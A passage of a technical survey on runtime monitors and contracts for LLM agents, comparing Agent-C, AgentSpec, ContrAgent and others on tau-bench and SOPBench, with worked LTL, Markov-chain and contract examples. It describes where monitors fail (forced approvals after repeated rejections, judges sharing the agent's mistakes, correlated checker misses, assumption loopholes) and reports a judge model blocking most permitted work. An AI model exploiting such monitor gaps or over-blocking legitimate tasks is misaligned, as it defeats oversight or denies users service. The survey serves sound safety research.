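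### Replacing a call while the model writes it

Agent-C, whose rule language appeared earlier, tries to replace a bad call before it runs. A language model writes text in small pieces called tokens, choosing each from a list of candidates with probabilities. A rejected call therefore doesn't have to end the run, because the model can write something else at the same point. Suppose that the shop's agent begins to write an order lookup before it has identified the customer. Kamath and colleagues describe the following loop:

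1. **Parse.** The model writes the tool's name and then its arguments, one at a time, in a fixed format. Agent-C checks the type of each argument. If the model writes text where a number belongs, Agent-C discards only that argument.
2. **Query.** Once the call has all its arguments, Agent-C reads any stored facts that the rules need, such as who owns the order.
3. **Check.** It adds the call to the trace and asks an SMT solver whether any continuation could still satisfy the rules.
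4. **Backtrack.** The lookup has no identification before it, so no continuation can help. Agent-C discards the tokens back to the start of the tool's name.
5. **Resample.** The model writes again, with a penalty that makes the same violation less likely. This time it may call the identity service, or ask the customer for an email address.

If a set number of attempts fail, Agent-C records an error message in place of a tool call. The message lists possible reasons for the failure, and the model reads it before its next step.

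Kamath and colleagues say that Agent-C checks even incomplete tool calls, but in their published algorithm this partial check covers only types. The solver tests the temporal rules once the call is complete, which is still early enough to prevent harm because the tool hasn't run yet.

They prove that a compliant trace stays compliant when a call returned by the loop is added to it. The proof is short because the algorithm returns a real tool call only after the solver has found a compliant continuation. If the solver gives no answer within its two-minute limit, Agent-C discards the call. A slow solver can therefore block calls that would have been useful to the shop, but it can't allow a violation.

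For R3, "complies" means only that a confirmation could still come, so Agent-C lets the refund through. When the model tries to finish, the solver checks the trace again with an end marker added. If the confirmation is missing, the run ends in an error state. The proof covers every run that ends normally, but a run that ends in the error state may have left a customer without a confirmation. Agent-C can block calls but doesn't insert its own, so it enforces R1 and R2 but only reports a failure of R3.

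Backtracking within a call requires the probabilities of all candidate tokens. Developers have these for *open-weight* models, which they can download and run themselves. Companies that sell access to closed models don't provide these probabilities, so for those models Agent-C has to discard the whole call and send the entire prompt again. The solver's check and the guarantee stay the same, but this takes more computation. Kamath and colleagues ran both versions on Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model. In retail tasks, the version without backtracking discarded 257 tokens per use of the agent and completed 36.5% of tasks, while the version with backtracking discarded 18 tokens and completed 42.1%.

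### Agent-C's results on τ-bench

Kamath and colleagues tested Agent-C on τ-bench, a benchmark in which a language model plays a customer and the agent must follow a written company policy. The benchmark has 115 retail and 50 airline tasks. They added 34 adversarial tasks, in which the customer wants something the policy forbids.

With Agent-C, conformance to the policy over all 199 tasks rose from 77.4% to 100% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 83.7% to 100% for GPT-5. Much of the gain came from the 34 adversarial tasks, which included 22 of the 45 tasks in which Claude broke the policy without Agent-C.

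The results for ordinary tasks give a better idea of daily work. *Utility* here is the share of tasks that the agent completed without breaking the policy:

| Model and domain | Conformance without Agent-C | Utility without Agent-C | Utility with Agent-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, retail | 93.0% | 76.5% | 80.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, airline | 70.0% | 42.0% | 43.5% |
| GPT-5, retail | 91.9% | 71.0% | 73.6% |
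| GPT-5, airline | 71.3% | 38.0% | 42.8% |

In the paper's abstract, overall utility rises from 71.8% to 75.2% for Claude and from 66.1% to 70.6% for GPT-5. Pooling the ordinary tasks in the table gives lower figures, rising from about 66% to 69% for Claude and from about 61% to 64% for GPT-5. Either way, the gain is three to five percentage points.

Blocking calls raises an agent's utility score partly because of how utility is defined. An unguarded agent scores zero on a task it completes by breaking the policy, so blocking the violation doesn't lower the score, and the agent gains a point if it then finds a permitted way to complete the task. The higher score therefore doesn't show that agents complete more tasks overall when Agent-C supervises them.

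The 100% score measures conformance to the rules that Kamath and colleagues wrote, and a system that discards every call that breaks those rules should reach 100% by construction. The score is good evidence that the software works as designed and that agents can still do their jobs under it, but it is not evidence that the formulas capture the policy. For instance, the loose gift-card condition described earlier could let through a refund that the policy forbids.

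Kamath and colleagues also tested AgentSpec in the same experiments, using rules they wrote from the same policies. With Qwen3-32B, a larger open-weight model, AgentSpec reached 84% conformance on ordinary retail tasks and 79% on airline tasks. Its utility was 37% in retail, well below Agent-C's 53%, but 39% in the airline domain, slightly above Agent-C's 36%. Agent-C took 480 seconds per ordinary task, compared with 409 for AgentSpec and 333 for the unguarded agent.

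### AgentSpec's results by domain

Wang and colleagues tested AgentSpec in three domains, with rules that they wrote by hand or adapted from earlier work:

| Domain | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Running code | Risky instructions in 25 categories, which led the agent to try to run code 422 times | The rules flagged 333 attempts, and human inspection then allowed 58 of them |
| Controlling a robot | Household tasks in ten hazard categories | The agent completed no hazardous task in any category; without AgentSpec it had completed up to 79% of them |
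| Driving | Eight scenarios in which a car had broken a traffic law or failed to finish its journey | The car complied in every run |

Wang and colleagues report that AgentSpec stopped over 90% of unsafe code executions. The rules flagged 79% of all attempts, or 91% without two categories in which the agent ran code that lacked the flaw the instruction had asked for. Both figures include the category for side channels, which leak information indirectly, for instance through a program's timing. In that category, the rules flagged only 3 of 25 attempts.

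The 58 attempts allowed after inspection show why a response milder than a block can be useful. The rules had flagged code that looked risky, such as programs that write to files, but the researchers who played the user's part judged it harmless. Automatic blocking would have stopped all 58 attempts unnecessarily. But a real user who is often asked to inspect code might start to approve it without reading it.

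In the robot tests, enforcing the rules slightly reduced the share of safe tasks that the agent completed, from 58.6% to 54.3%. One rule prevented 96 hazardous scenarios on its own. It stops the robot from pouring liquid onto anything not on a list of suitable targets, which includes houseplants but not laptops. The worst mistake such a list can cause with an unfamiliar object is blocking a harmless action.

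The driving rules replace behaviour instead of stopping it. If a vehicle ahead comes closer than 10 metres, one rule changes the distances the car keeps when it follows, yields and overtakes. This rule resembles a backup controller but lacks the proof that the new behaviour stays safe. The rules were written in an earlier project to repair these same scenarios, so the perfect score shows that AgentSpec can express and apply them, but it is little evidence of how they would work in new situations on the road.

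The checks took little time. Evaluating a rule's conditions took 2.8 milliseconds on average for code, where a whole task took 25 seconds, and 1.1 milliseconds for the robot, where a whole task took 10 seconds.

### Success and safety on written procedures

Xiao and colleagues measured both demands on an enforcer in a live test of ContrAgent. They used SOPBench, whose customer-service tasks come with an explicit procedure and a label that says whether the procedure permits the customer's request. The test covered seven domains, including banking, healthcare and hotels, with 40 tasks in each, and the agent ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash. *Success* is the share of permitted tasks that the agent completed, and *safety* is the share of forbidden tasks that ended with the request correctly blocked:

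| Condition | Success | Safety | Extra time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent without the procedure | 91% | 32% | None |
| Procedure in the agent's prompt | 64% | 94% | 0.905 s |
| Second language model judges each call | 24% | 98% | 1.34 s |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% | 0.135 s |

The judging model was as safe as ContrAgent and came close to soundness, but it blocked so much legitimate work that the agent completed only a quarter of the permitted tasks, which is a serious failure of transparency.

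The difference was larger for longer procedures. The agent that read the procedure in its prompt completed 87% of the permitted tasks when the procedure had one or two constraints, but 18% when it had ten or more. ContrAgent completed at least 77% in every group. With Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a weaker model, the safety rate of prompting fell from 94% to 45%. ContrAgent's stayed at 98%, because a formula's result for a call does not depend on which model proposed it, but its success rate fell from 90% to 68% because the weaker model was worse at the tasks themselves.

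Xiao and colleagues compiled ContrAgent's rules from the benchmark's own procedures, which are already structured. A shop might not have that advantage and would then have to translate a prose policy with gaps and ambiguities.

Another of their results is a reason for caution about the 98%. When they replayed the same rules over recorded runs of the same model, the rules caught only 54.7% of 95 unsafe runs. The unguarded agent already handled 32% of the forbidden tasks correctly. If the rules had stopped 54.7% of the remaining cases in the live test, safety would have been about 69%. The two tests use different runs, so their results needn't match, but the gap is large enough that it would be worth having another team repeat the live test.

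ContrAgent probably succeeds partly because of its feedback. When it rejects a call, it returns a message with the rule involved, a short explanation and, where possible, the action that has to come first. In the shop, it might tell the agent to identify the customer before the lookup. ContrAgent can also redirect a call to a safe alternative or pass the case to a person.

ContrAgent sends the message earlier for rules that require an action. If a rule requires a confirmation to be the agent's next action after a refund, ContrAgent prompts the agent for it as soon as the refund goes through and rejects any other action. For R3, which sets no deadline, it prompts the agent for whatever is missing at the end of the session, though the agent can still ignore the prompt.

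Feedback doesn't always work. In healthcare, success fell from 90% to 83% because the agent didn't try again after receiving the message, although it was free to do so.

### When blocking doesn't lead to safe work

In *The Verifier Tax*, Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026) found this problem on a much larger scale. They ran 2,970 τ-bench sessions with two open-weight models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B. In the supervised versions, the same model planned, proposed an action, and then judged whether to allow it. For the judging step, one version gave the model the company's policy rules and another gave it only general guidance. After a rejection, the model received a written critique and tried again.

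In retail tasks with GPT-OSS-20B, the judge intercepted 94.1% of non-compliant proposals. But *safe success*, the share of sessions that reached the goal and kept to the policy throughout, stayed below 5% in all but one setting, where it was 5.3%. Agents often reached the goal in another way that also broke the policy. Supervision also multiplied the number of tokens by 2.0 to 2.8, which is the "tax" in the title.

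Sah and colleagues conclude that judges can recognise violations but agents can't recover from a block. Their data only partly support the second claim. Safe success was between 0% and 2.6% without a judge, so supervision can't have caused the low figures. The agents also failed at most tasks whether or not they were blocked, with overall success in 18.7% of sessions where the judge rejected something and no other error occurred, and in 21.3% of sessions with neither a rejection nor an error.

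The first half of the conclusion is also doubtful. The system let a proposal through if the judge had rejected three in a row, but these forced approvals happened in only 28 sessions. In retail with GPT-OSS-20B and the policy-aware judge, 20.9% of all sessions reached the goal with a violation and 0.6% did so without one. Forced approvals are far too rare to explain the 20.9%, so the judge must have approved most of the actions that a later audit counted as violations.

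These results look very different from those of Agent-C and ContrAgent, but the three studies differ in almost every part of the set-up:

| | Agent-C | ContrAgent | Sah and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's model | Three Qwen3 models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash and Flash-Lite | GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B |
| What checks a call | A solver, with hand-written rules and access to stored data | Formulas compiled from the benchmark's procedures | The agent's own model, with a different prompt |
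| After a rejection | Another attempt at the same point, then an error message | A message that can give the required next step | A written critique |
| After repeated rejections | The call stays blocked | The call stays blocked | The third proposal goes through |

Model size can't be the whole explanation. Qwen3-8B is about the same size as GLM-4-9B, and with Agent-C it completed 42% of ordinary retail tasks without breaking a rule. GLM-4-9B completed 2.9% of them with the policy-aware judge.

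Some of that gap existed before any enforcement. Without a guardrail, Qwen3-8B completed 11.3% of retail tasks in compliance with the policy, compared with 2.6% for GLM-4-9B. The two teams used different models to play the customer, and Sah and colleagues limited each session to 15 or 30 turns. Each team also scored violations against its own list. A session that satisfies all of Agent-C's rules might still fail Sah and colleagues' audit, so part of Agent-C's lead may come from how each team defined a violation.

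The remaining gap probably has more to do with the type of check. Agent-C raised Qwen3-8B's compliant completions from 11% to 42%, while the policy-aware judge raised GLM-4-9B's only from 2.6% to 2.9%. A small model that misunderstands a policy when it acts is likely to misunderstand it again when it judges, whereas a solver doesn't share the agent's mistakes. Confirming this would require testing a solver and a judging model on the same agent, with the same messages after each block and one independent audit.

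The shop should measure how often the agent completes tasks safely, as well as how many calls the monitor blocks. A monitor can block 94% of the violations it looks for while customers still leave without help or the agent breaks a rule that nobody wrote down.

### Intervening before the violation

All these systems wait until the agent proposes a forbidden action. ProbGuard, which three of AgentSpec's developers helped build, tries to act earlier. According to Xiao and colleagues, it estimates future risk with a learned model of the agent and intervenes when the risk passes a threshold.

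The learned model is a *Markov chain*, a set of states with a probability for each move from one state to another. Suppose that the shop's records show two kinds of open session, "ordinary" and "dispute", where a dispute means that the customer is arguing about a refund. A session can end in a violation or close safely:

| Current state | Next: dispute | Next: violation | Next: safe close |
|---|---|---|---|
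| Ordinary | 10% | 0% | 90% |
| Dispute | 50% | 15% | 35% |

Let x be the chance that a session now in dispute ends in a violation. The violation either comes at the next step, with probability 0.15, or the dispute continues, with probability 0.5, and the chance is x again. So:

x = 0.15 + 0.5x

This gives x = 0.3. An ordinary session turns into a dispute one time in ten, so its risk is 0.1 × 0.3, or 3%.

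If the shop sets the threshold at 20%, the monitor intervenes as soon as a dispute begins, on average two steps before the session would have ended. But 70% of these interventions are false alarms, because the disputes would have closed safely. If the shop lowers the threshold to 2%, the warning comes one step earlier, but the monitor intervenes in every session, and 97% of them needed no intervention. At 40%, it never intervenes. Earlier warnings produce more false alarms, so a claim about how far ahead a system can predict trouble is hard to judge without its false-alarm rate.

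The calculation assumes that the next step depends only on the current state, so the state must include anything in the history that affects the risk. If customers who have already had two refunds argue harder, the shop needs a separate state for them. The calculation also assumes that future sessions will resemble the recorded ones. A new version of the language model can change every probability in the table, and so can a customer who learns which requests set off the alarm. Rare violations are also hard to estimate. Even if the shop has seen 30 violations in 100 disputes, the true risk could easily be anywhere from 21% to 39%.

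AgentGuard addresses the second assumption with an online model, which it updates while the agent runs. The model can follow changes in behaviour that a fixed one would miss, but its estimates are least reliable early in a run, when it has few events to learn from.

The shop doesn't need to predict violations of R2, because the monitor can check the amount when the agent proposes the refund. This check raises no false alarms if the amount is recorded correctly. Prediction is worth the false alarms when blocking an action at the last moment would be too late. A car that needs 40 metres to stop can't wait until it is 10 metres from a pedestrian to brake, and a person who has to take over a difficult conversation needs time to read it.

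## Combining specifications and combining agents

The shop will soon have more than three rules, and perhaps more than one agent. It would save a lot of work if it could check each piece once and still rely on the results after putting the pieces together. Researchers call a method that allows this *compositional*, but they use the word for three different claims:

- **Meaning.** One can work out what a formula means from what its parts mean.
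- **Checking.** Separate monitors can check separate rules, and their verdicts together settle the whole set.
- **Guarantees.** Facts about each component add up to a fact about the whole system.

None of the three implies the others.

### An expression that allows less than its parts

On complete traces, LTL's semantics is compositional. For example, the traces that satisfy φ ∧ ψ are exactly those that satisfy both φ and ψ. The Runtime Monitoring Language (RML) is somewhat less simple in this respect, in exchange for speed. Ancona, Mascardi and Ferrando (2020) illustrate this loss of simplicity in *Can determinism and compositionality coexist in RML?* with the expression a?(ab)?, where a question mark makes the part before it optional.

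Let a be a lookup and b a refund. The expression then describes a session with perhaps a lookup, followed by perhaps a lookup and a refund. Joining the two parts in the ordinary way allows four sessions, but RML allows only three:

| Session | Ordinary joining | RML |
|---|---|---|
| No events | Allowed | Allowed |
| Lookup | Allowed | Allowed |
| Lookup, refund | Allowed | Rejected |
| Lookup, lookup, refund | Allowed | Allowed |

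RML assigns each event to the leftmost part of the expression that can accept it, and never revises that choice. In the rejected session, the lookup is assigned to the optional a on the left. The rest of the expression then requires another lookup, but the next event is a refund. A monitor that tracked both readings would accept the session, but the number of readings to track can grow exponentially.

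Ancona and colleagues prove that one can still compute the meaning of an RML expression from its parts, using more complicated operators that account for the preference for the left. This doesn't help a rule writer who reads the expression in the ordinary way. The writer would do better to use (a(b | ab)?)?, where the bar means "or". This version allows all four sessions, and no event fits two parts at once.

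### Rules that block each other

A complete trace satisfies a set of rules exactly when it satisfies each rule, so separate monitors are enough to judge a finished session. Xiao and colleagues designed ContrAgent to work this way. During a run, however, two rules may each still be satisfiable even though no continuation satisfies both.

Suppose that two teams at the shop each write a rule for customers who fail the identity check. The support team wants the agent to escalate the case to a person next, and the security team wants it to log the failure next:

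E: G(fail → X escalate)

L: G(fail → X log)

The agent takes one action per step, which gives a third formula:

N: G ¬(escalate ∧ log)

Suppose rule L requires the agent's next action after a failed check to be a log entry, and rule E requires it to be an escalation. Each rule is reasonable by itself, but if both are enforced, the agent can't do anything after a failed check. The monitor for L blocks an escalation, the monitor for E blocks a log entry, and any other action breaks both rules.

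A natural way to look for such conflicts in advance is to use a solver to search for a trace that satisfies E ∧ L ∧ N. The solver can find one by choosing a session in which the customer passes the check. *Fail* is then false throughout, so E and L hold automatically. In research on business processes, where similar rules are common, *Explain, Adapt and Retrain* (2023) calls such a rule *vacuously satisfied*.

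The engineer therefore has to require the trigger as well, by testing E ∧ L ∧ N ∧ F fail. The check must then fail at some position i. E requires an escalation at i + 1, L requires a log entry there, and N forbids the two together, so no trace satisfies the formula. If the rules use weak next, however, a trace that ends right after the failed check can still satisfy it. The engineer then has to replace F fail with F(fail ∧ X true), which requires at least one event after the failed check.

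Once the conflict is known, it is easy to repair. For example, the agent could log the failure first and escalate immediately afterwards:

G(fail → X(log ∧ X escalate))

An engineer can check a larger set of rules for conflicts by requiring each trigger in turn. Requiring all of them in one trace could raise false alarms, since some triggers never occur in the same session. Testing them one at a time misses conflicts that arise only when two triggers coincide, so pairs need testing too. Thirty rules with different triggers have 435 pairs, which is still manageable for a program.

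Even these tests let the solver choose what the customer and the tools do. Suppose one rule requires the agent to close every session within ten events and another forbids closing before the mail service reports delivery. A trace with a prompt delivery report satisfies both rules, but the agent can't follow both if the report never comes. A stronger test checks whether the agent has a way to comply whatever its surroundings do, a property logicians call *realizability*.

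### ContrAgent's search for conflicts

Each rule in ContrAgent's library has an assumption A about the agent's surroundings and a guarantee G about what the agent does. To look for conflicts, the system tests whether a single trace can satisfy all of them:

(A₁ ∧ G₁) ∧ (A₂ ∧ G₂) ∧ … ∧ (Aₙ ∧ Gₙ)

This forces every assumption to hold, but it doesn't force a trigger inside a guarantee to occur. If the shop enters E and L as guarantees with the assumption "true", the test misses their conflict. The test would find it if the shop made "F fail" the assumption of both rules, but ContrAgent would then score every completed session without a failed check as a failure of the agent's surroundings. Adding "F fail" only to the test avoids this side effect.

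If no trace satisfies the combined formula, the engineer needs to know which rules are responsible. *Computing unsatisfiable cores for LTLf specifications* (2022) defines a *minimal unsatisfiable core* as a group of formulas that no trace satisfies together, but that becomes satisfiable if one removes any single member. Suppose that the shop has nobody on duty at night and adds a rule Q, G ¬escalate. With F fail added to the test, the rules now contain two minimal cores:

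- E, Q and F fail
- E, L, N and F fail

R1, R2 and R3 are in neither core, so the engineer can ignore them. Changing L would repair only the conflict in the longer core, while removing E would repair both. This is a good reason to list every core, as ContrAgent does with a tool from the same researchers as *Enumerating Minimal Unsatisfiable Cores of LTLf formulas* (2024).

ContrAgent doesn't report a core as a conflict if its assumptions contradict each other. For example, a rule for weekdays and a rule for weekends never apply at the same time. ContrAgent also encodes for the solver how numerical conditions relate, since the solver would otherwise treat "at most 5 calls" and "more than 7 calls" as unrelated propositions that could both be true.

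*Measuring Inconsistency in Declarative Process Specifications* (2022) suggests ranking conflicts by how long they last, so that a conflict over the next step counts as less severe than one over many later steps. That ranking could mislead the shop, because E and L conflict over only one step, but the agent never gets past that step if a monitor blocks violations.

### Contracts between components

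With several agents, the shop also has to know what each agent relies on. Engineers have long had this problem with cars and aircraft, whose parts come from many suppliers. *Contracts for System Design* (Benveniste, Caillaud and colleagues, 2018) argues that designers should write down what they assume about the other parts of a system, because these assumptions are often hidden and the resulting faults appear only when someone assembles the parts.

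An *assume-guarantee contract* is a pair C = (A, G). The assumption A is the set of traces in which the component's surroundings behave as it needs, and the guarantee G is the set of traces in which the component does its job. Let M be the set of traces that a component can produce, E the set that its environment can produce, and ¬A the set of traces outside A:

| Statement | Definition |
|---|---|
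| M implements C | M ⊆ G ∪ ¬A |
| E is a valid environment for C | E ⊆ A |
| C is consistent, so an implementation exists | G ∪ ¬A ≠ ∅ |
| C is compatible, so a valid environment exists | A ≠ ∅ |
| C₁ refines C₂ | A₁ ⊇ A₂ and G₁ ⊆ G₂ |
| C₁ ⊗ C₂ is the composition of C₁ and C₂ | Its guarantee is G₁ ∩ G₂, and its assumption is (A₁ ∩ A₂) ∪ ¬(G₁ ∩ G₂) |

The definition of implementation allows a component to do anything once the assumption A fails. Two contracts with different guarantees G can therefore permit the same components. To remove this ambiguity, the definitions of refinement and composition use the *saturated* guarantee, G ∪ ¬A, in place of G.

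*A Mechanically Verified Theory of Contracts* (Kastenbaum, Boyer and Talpin, 2021) checks the theory with Coq, a proof checker like Lean. It proves that if C₁ refines C₂, every component that implements C₁ also implements C₂, and every environment that suits C₂ also suits C₁. Refinement therefore lets the shop replace one component with another without examining the rest of the system again.

Consistency is a weak condition for the same reason that the plain satisfiability test is. A contract that guarantees something impossible still counts as consistent if its assumption can fail, because a component can comply in the traces where the assumption doesn't hold. An engineer should also check that A ∩ G isn't empty.

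### Composing an identity agent with a refund agent

Suppose the shop splits its agent in two. One agent identifies customers and the other issues refunds. Three sets of traces matter:

- **S:** the identity service reports a match only for the real owner of an account.
- **T:** the identity agent sends the message "identified" only for the real owner.
- **P:** the refund agent pays only the real owner.

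The identity agent's contract is (S, T), and the refund agent's is (T, P). Their saturated guarantees are T ∪ ¬S and P ∪ ¬T. The composition formula gives:

G = (T ∪ ¬S) ∩ (P ∪ ¬T)

A = (S ∩ T) ∪ ¬G = S ∪ (T ∩ ¬P)

In the traces in T ∩ ¬P, the refund agent receives correct messages and still pays the wrong person. A refund agent that implements its contract never does this, so the pair needs to assume only S about the outside world. If S holds, the identity agent guarantees T, and the refund agent then guarantees P. The composition therefore refines the contract (S, P), which is what the shop wants from the two agents together.

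Suppose the shop finds a cheaper identity agent that guarantees the same T but works only if customers write in English. The new contract assumes more than the old one, so it isn't a refinement. The replacement would still pass a test that compared only the guarantees.

This example goes further than ContrAgent, which applies contracts to one agent at a time. Xiao and colleagues leave composition and refinement across agents to future work. In their system, the split between assumption and guarantee mainly shows whether the agent or its environment is at fault. The assumption may mention only things the agent doesn't decide, such as tool results, user input, permissions and other agents' actions. ContrAgent attributes a failure to the environment if the assumption fails permanently, and to the agent if the guarantee fails permanently while the assumption could still hold.

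An assumption can also become a loophole. In an example from Xiao and colleagues, a contract guarantees that refunds stay within the authorized limit, assuming that a policy service supplies valid authorization data. If the service sends invalid data, the contract no longer restricts refunds. A hard limit such as R2 is therefore safer without any assumptions.

### Assumptions that go in a circle

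In the shop's example, the refund agent relies on the identity agent, which relies on the identity service. A problem arises if the two agents rely on each other. Suppose the identity agent skips its check for any customer the refund agent has already accepted. Let X mean that the refund agent accepts only real owners, and Y that the identity agent vouches only for real owners. The identity agent's contract is then (X, Y), and the refund agent's is (Y, X).

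Even if each of two agents guarantees what the other assumes, both guarantees can fail. For example, a refund agent might accept a fraudster because an identity agent vouched for him, while the identity agent vouched for him because the refund agent accepted him. Neither agent has broken its contract, because each contract's assumption was false.

Using the composition formula avoids this mistake. For these two contracts, it gives the assumption X ∪ Y, so somebody still has to ensure that at least one of the agents accepts only real owners. Nothing outside the two agents can do that, and an engineer who calculates the composition will see that the assumption isn't guaranteed.

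Some circular arguments are valid. Suppose a refund agent keeps the day's total under a limit as long as a ledger agent has reported correct totals at every earlier step. The ledger agent reports correct totals as long as the refund agent has recorded every refund at every earlier step. At the first step where either agent fails, both assumptions have held at all earlier steps, so the failure would violate that agent's contract. Therefore, neither agent can be the first to fail.

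That argument requires a first failure, so it works for safety properties but not for liveness properties. If the refund agent must eventually pay provided the ledger agent eventually opens an entry, and the ledger agent must eventually open an entry provided the refund agent eventually pays, both can wait forever without breaking their contracts.

### Contracts for teams of learning agents

*Assume/Guarantee Contracts for the Compositional Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning of Heterogeneous Teams* (Klukas and Neary, 2026) avoids circularity by having the team work on one subtask at a time. The agents learn by trial and error in small grid worlds. In one, a knight, a rook and a king move like chess pieces and press plates that open gates until the king can reach a throne.

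A contract in this system has five parts:

- the events that the component is responsible for, such as pressing the blue plate
- an automaton that tracks how far the task has progressed
- a time limit for each event
- a required probability of success for each event
- a rule for choosing which event to attempt next

A component satisfies the contract if it follows the rule for choosing the next event and achieves each event within the time limit, with at least the required probability, from every state in which the team might begin that event. Klukas and Neary prove that if two components satisfy their contracts and share no events, and the combined assignment of agents is feasible, then the combined component satisfies the combined contract. The proof is short because every requirement concerns a single event.

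Requiring success from every starting state makes it safe to multiply probabilities. If an agent completes a step at least 99% of the time from any state that earlier steps might leave behind, then what happened earlier can't lower that figure. Ten such steps in a row all succeed with probability at least 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%.

During training, the system assigns events to agents, measures how often each event succeeds and reassigns those with low success rates. In the chess example, the king succeeded at the first plate only 1% of the time, so the team switched to another route through the maze. By the end, the six events on that route had measured success rates between 98% and 100%, which multiply to about 96%. On three other tasks with five training runs each, the teams succeeded in every final evaluation. In a timing pilot, comparable methods took roughly 7 to 11 times as long to train.

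But Klukas and Neary acknowledge that the measured rates are estimates from trial runs, not proven lower bounds for the worst starting state, so the 96% isn't a guarantee. They also assume that idle agents never interfere with the agent at work. The shop couldn't easily assume this, since its agents share a database and may serve the same customer at once.

### When one correction undoes another approval

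A *gate* is a check between an agent's decision and its execution. Gates are easy to combine if they only approve or reject. The system blocks the action if any gate rejects it, and the order of the gates doesn't matter.

Adding up scores is less safe. Suppose three gates for identity, amount and evidence each give one point to an action that passes, and the shop requires two points. A $140 refund that fails only the amount gate still goes through. Besanson (2026) shows in *One Gate Is Not Enough* that, with weighted scores, an action rejected by a gate can pass if and only if the threshold is no higher than the largest total the gates can reach when one of them gives zero. The shop would therefore need a threshold above two points to block every action that fails a gate.

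Approve-or-reject gates become harder to combine once a gate can change the action. Suppose a customer returns a lamp, and the agent proposes a refund of $80 from an outdated price list. The amount gate approves it, then the evidence gate finds the real price and corrects the refund to $120. The refund now exceeds the $100 limit, but the agent pays it because the amount gate checked only the original amount. Conversely, if the agent proposes $120 and the real price is $80, the amount gate blocks a refund that would have been fine after the correction.

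Besanson's remedy is to make the corrections first, recalculate everything that depends on them, and then run every gate again on the final action. His soundness result, that the executed action satisfies every gate, rests on seven assumptions:

- Each gate gives the same answer to the same input.
- The number of corrections is limited.
- Repeating a replacement of faulty data changes nothing further.
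- The replacement data themselves pass the evidence gate.
- The system recalculates every value that depends on a correction.
- Every relevant gate checks the final action.
- Nothing relevant changes between the final check and the execution.

The last assumption is demanding for a shop with several agents, because another agent could spend the remaining budget in between.

Two correcting gates can also give different results in different orders. Besanson's example is an agent that orders stock. One gate replaces a wrong unit cost with the right one, and the other reduces the quantity until the order fits the budget. Suppose that the agent wants 100 units, its records show a cost of $1, the real cost is $2, and the budget is $100:

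| Order of corrections | After the first correction | After the second correction |
|---|---|---|
| Cost, then quantity | 100 units at $2, for $200 | 50 units at $2, for $100 |
| Quantity, then cost | 100 units at $1, for $100 | 100 units at $2, for $200 |

If the cost step runs first, the order fits the budget. If the quantity step runs first, the order passes the budget gate before the cost correction doubles the price. A final recheck would stop that order, so the company wouldn't lose money, but it would end up with no stock instead of 50 units.

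Besanson compared the two orders on a grid of 243 combinations of quantity, costs and budgets and found different results at 86 of them, or 35%. The results also differed at 150 of 200 further points off the grid. The order can therefore matter, but these figures don't measure how often it matters in practice, because they depend on which combinations are tested. Besanson describes the single-author study as a demonstration of a mechanism, and it made no calls to a language model.

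A fixed order solves the problem for these two gates. With three or more, one correction can make an earlier one necessary again, and Besanson offers no general solution. The system may also store a record as trusted when it has a fault that no gate tests for, and later use that record to "correct" other actions.

### Probabilities for a whole session

A language model won't keep every rule every time, so some contracts set a required probability. In *Agent Behavioral Contracts*, which Varun Bhardwaj introduced earlier in 2026, a contract lists *hard* constraints, which the agent must never break, and *soft* constraints, which it may break briefly if it recovers. For the shop, R2 would be hard and "answer in under 200 words" would be soft. Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, restate the central definition. An agent *(p, δ, k)-satisfies* a contract if,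 whenever a session starts with the contract's preconditions met, two statements are true:

- With probability at least p, all hard constraints hold at every turn.
- With probability at least p, whenever the share of soft constraints that hold drops below 1 − δ, it returns to at least 1 − δ within k turns.

Suppose the shop has five soft constraints and sets p = 0.95, δ = 0.2 and k = 2. If the agent breaks one soft constraint, 80% remain intact, which is acceptable. If it breaks two, only 60% remain intact, and it has two turns to recover. The hard and soft conditions may fail in different sessions, so these settings ensure that both hold in at least 90% of sessions, not 95%.

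The framework evaluates each turn without looking at earlier turns, so R1 again needs a stored "identified" flag.

For two agents in a chain, the framework first requires that they fit together. The output of the first agent must have the right type and meet the preconditions of the second, their policies must not contradict each other, and any recovery by the first must leave those preconditions intact. It then multiplies:

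p_chain ≥ p_A · p_B · p_h

Here p_A and p_B are the probabilities for the two agents, and p_h is the probability that the handover between them goes well. Unlike in Klukas and Neary's system, p_B isn't a minimum over every state the first agent might leave behind. Multiplying the probabilities therefore also requires assuming that, once the handover is valid, the second agent's success doesn't depend on how the first did its work.

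### Two checkers that fail together

Independence matters most if the shop adds a second checker as a backup. Suppose each of two checkers misses 5% of violations. What they achieve together depends on whether they miss the same ones:

| Relation between the failures | Both fail | Both succeed |
|---|---|---|
| Never on the same case | 0% | 90% |
| Independent | 0.25% | 90.25% |
| Always on the same case | 5% | 95% |

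If the shop assumes the checkers fail independently, it expects one violation in 400 to get past both. If they miss the same violations, one in 20 gets past both, and the second checker catches nothing the first one missed. In a chain where both agents have to succeed, shared failures help, because more sessions then have no failures. When agents tend to fail together, multiplying their individual probabilities therefore gives a cautious estimate for a chain but dangerously overestimates the safety of a backup.

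Bhardwaj and colleagues tested the assumption on 18,000 *missions*, or test tasks, in which one agent hands its work to another. They scored the results with fixed rules because a judging model could have introduced its own errors. When both agents were copies of Mistral Small 24B, both failed in 90.0% of the missions in which at least one failed.

That percentage depends partly on how often the agents fail. The paper gives a success rate of 61% for agents that share a model. If those agents failed independently, both would fail in about 24% of the missions in which either failed, so 90.0% is far above chance. If the shop's two checkers overlapped as much, both would miss the same 4.7% of violations, and the second checker would improve on the first by only 0.3 percentage points.

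Some missions are harder than others, and in a handover the second agent may inherit the first one's mistakes, so shared failures alone don't prove that the shared model is to blame. Bhardwaj and colleagues got better evidence by replacing the second agent with a different model, which significantly weakened the link between failures in all three arrangements of agents they tried. Choosing that model from another company made no further difference, although they had predicted it would. Their results support using a different model as the checker, but one small model is a narrow basis for estimating how much this would help with others.

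### A bound without independence

Without any assumption about how failures relate, the chance that m components all succeed is at least

max(0, p₁ + p₂ + … + pₘ − (m − 1))

This gives a useful figure of 90% for two components that each succeed 95% of the time, but a useless 0% for four components that each succeed 75% of the time.

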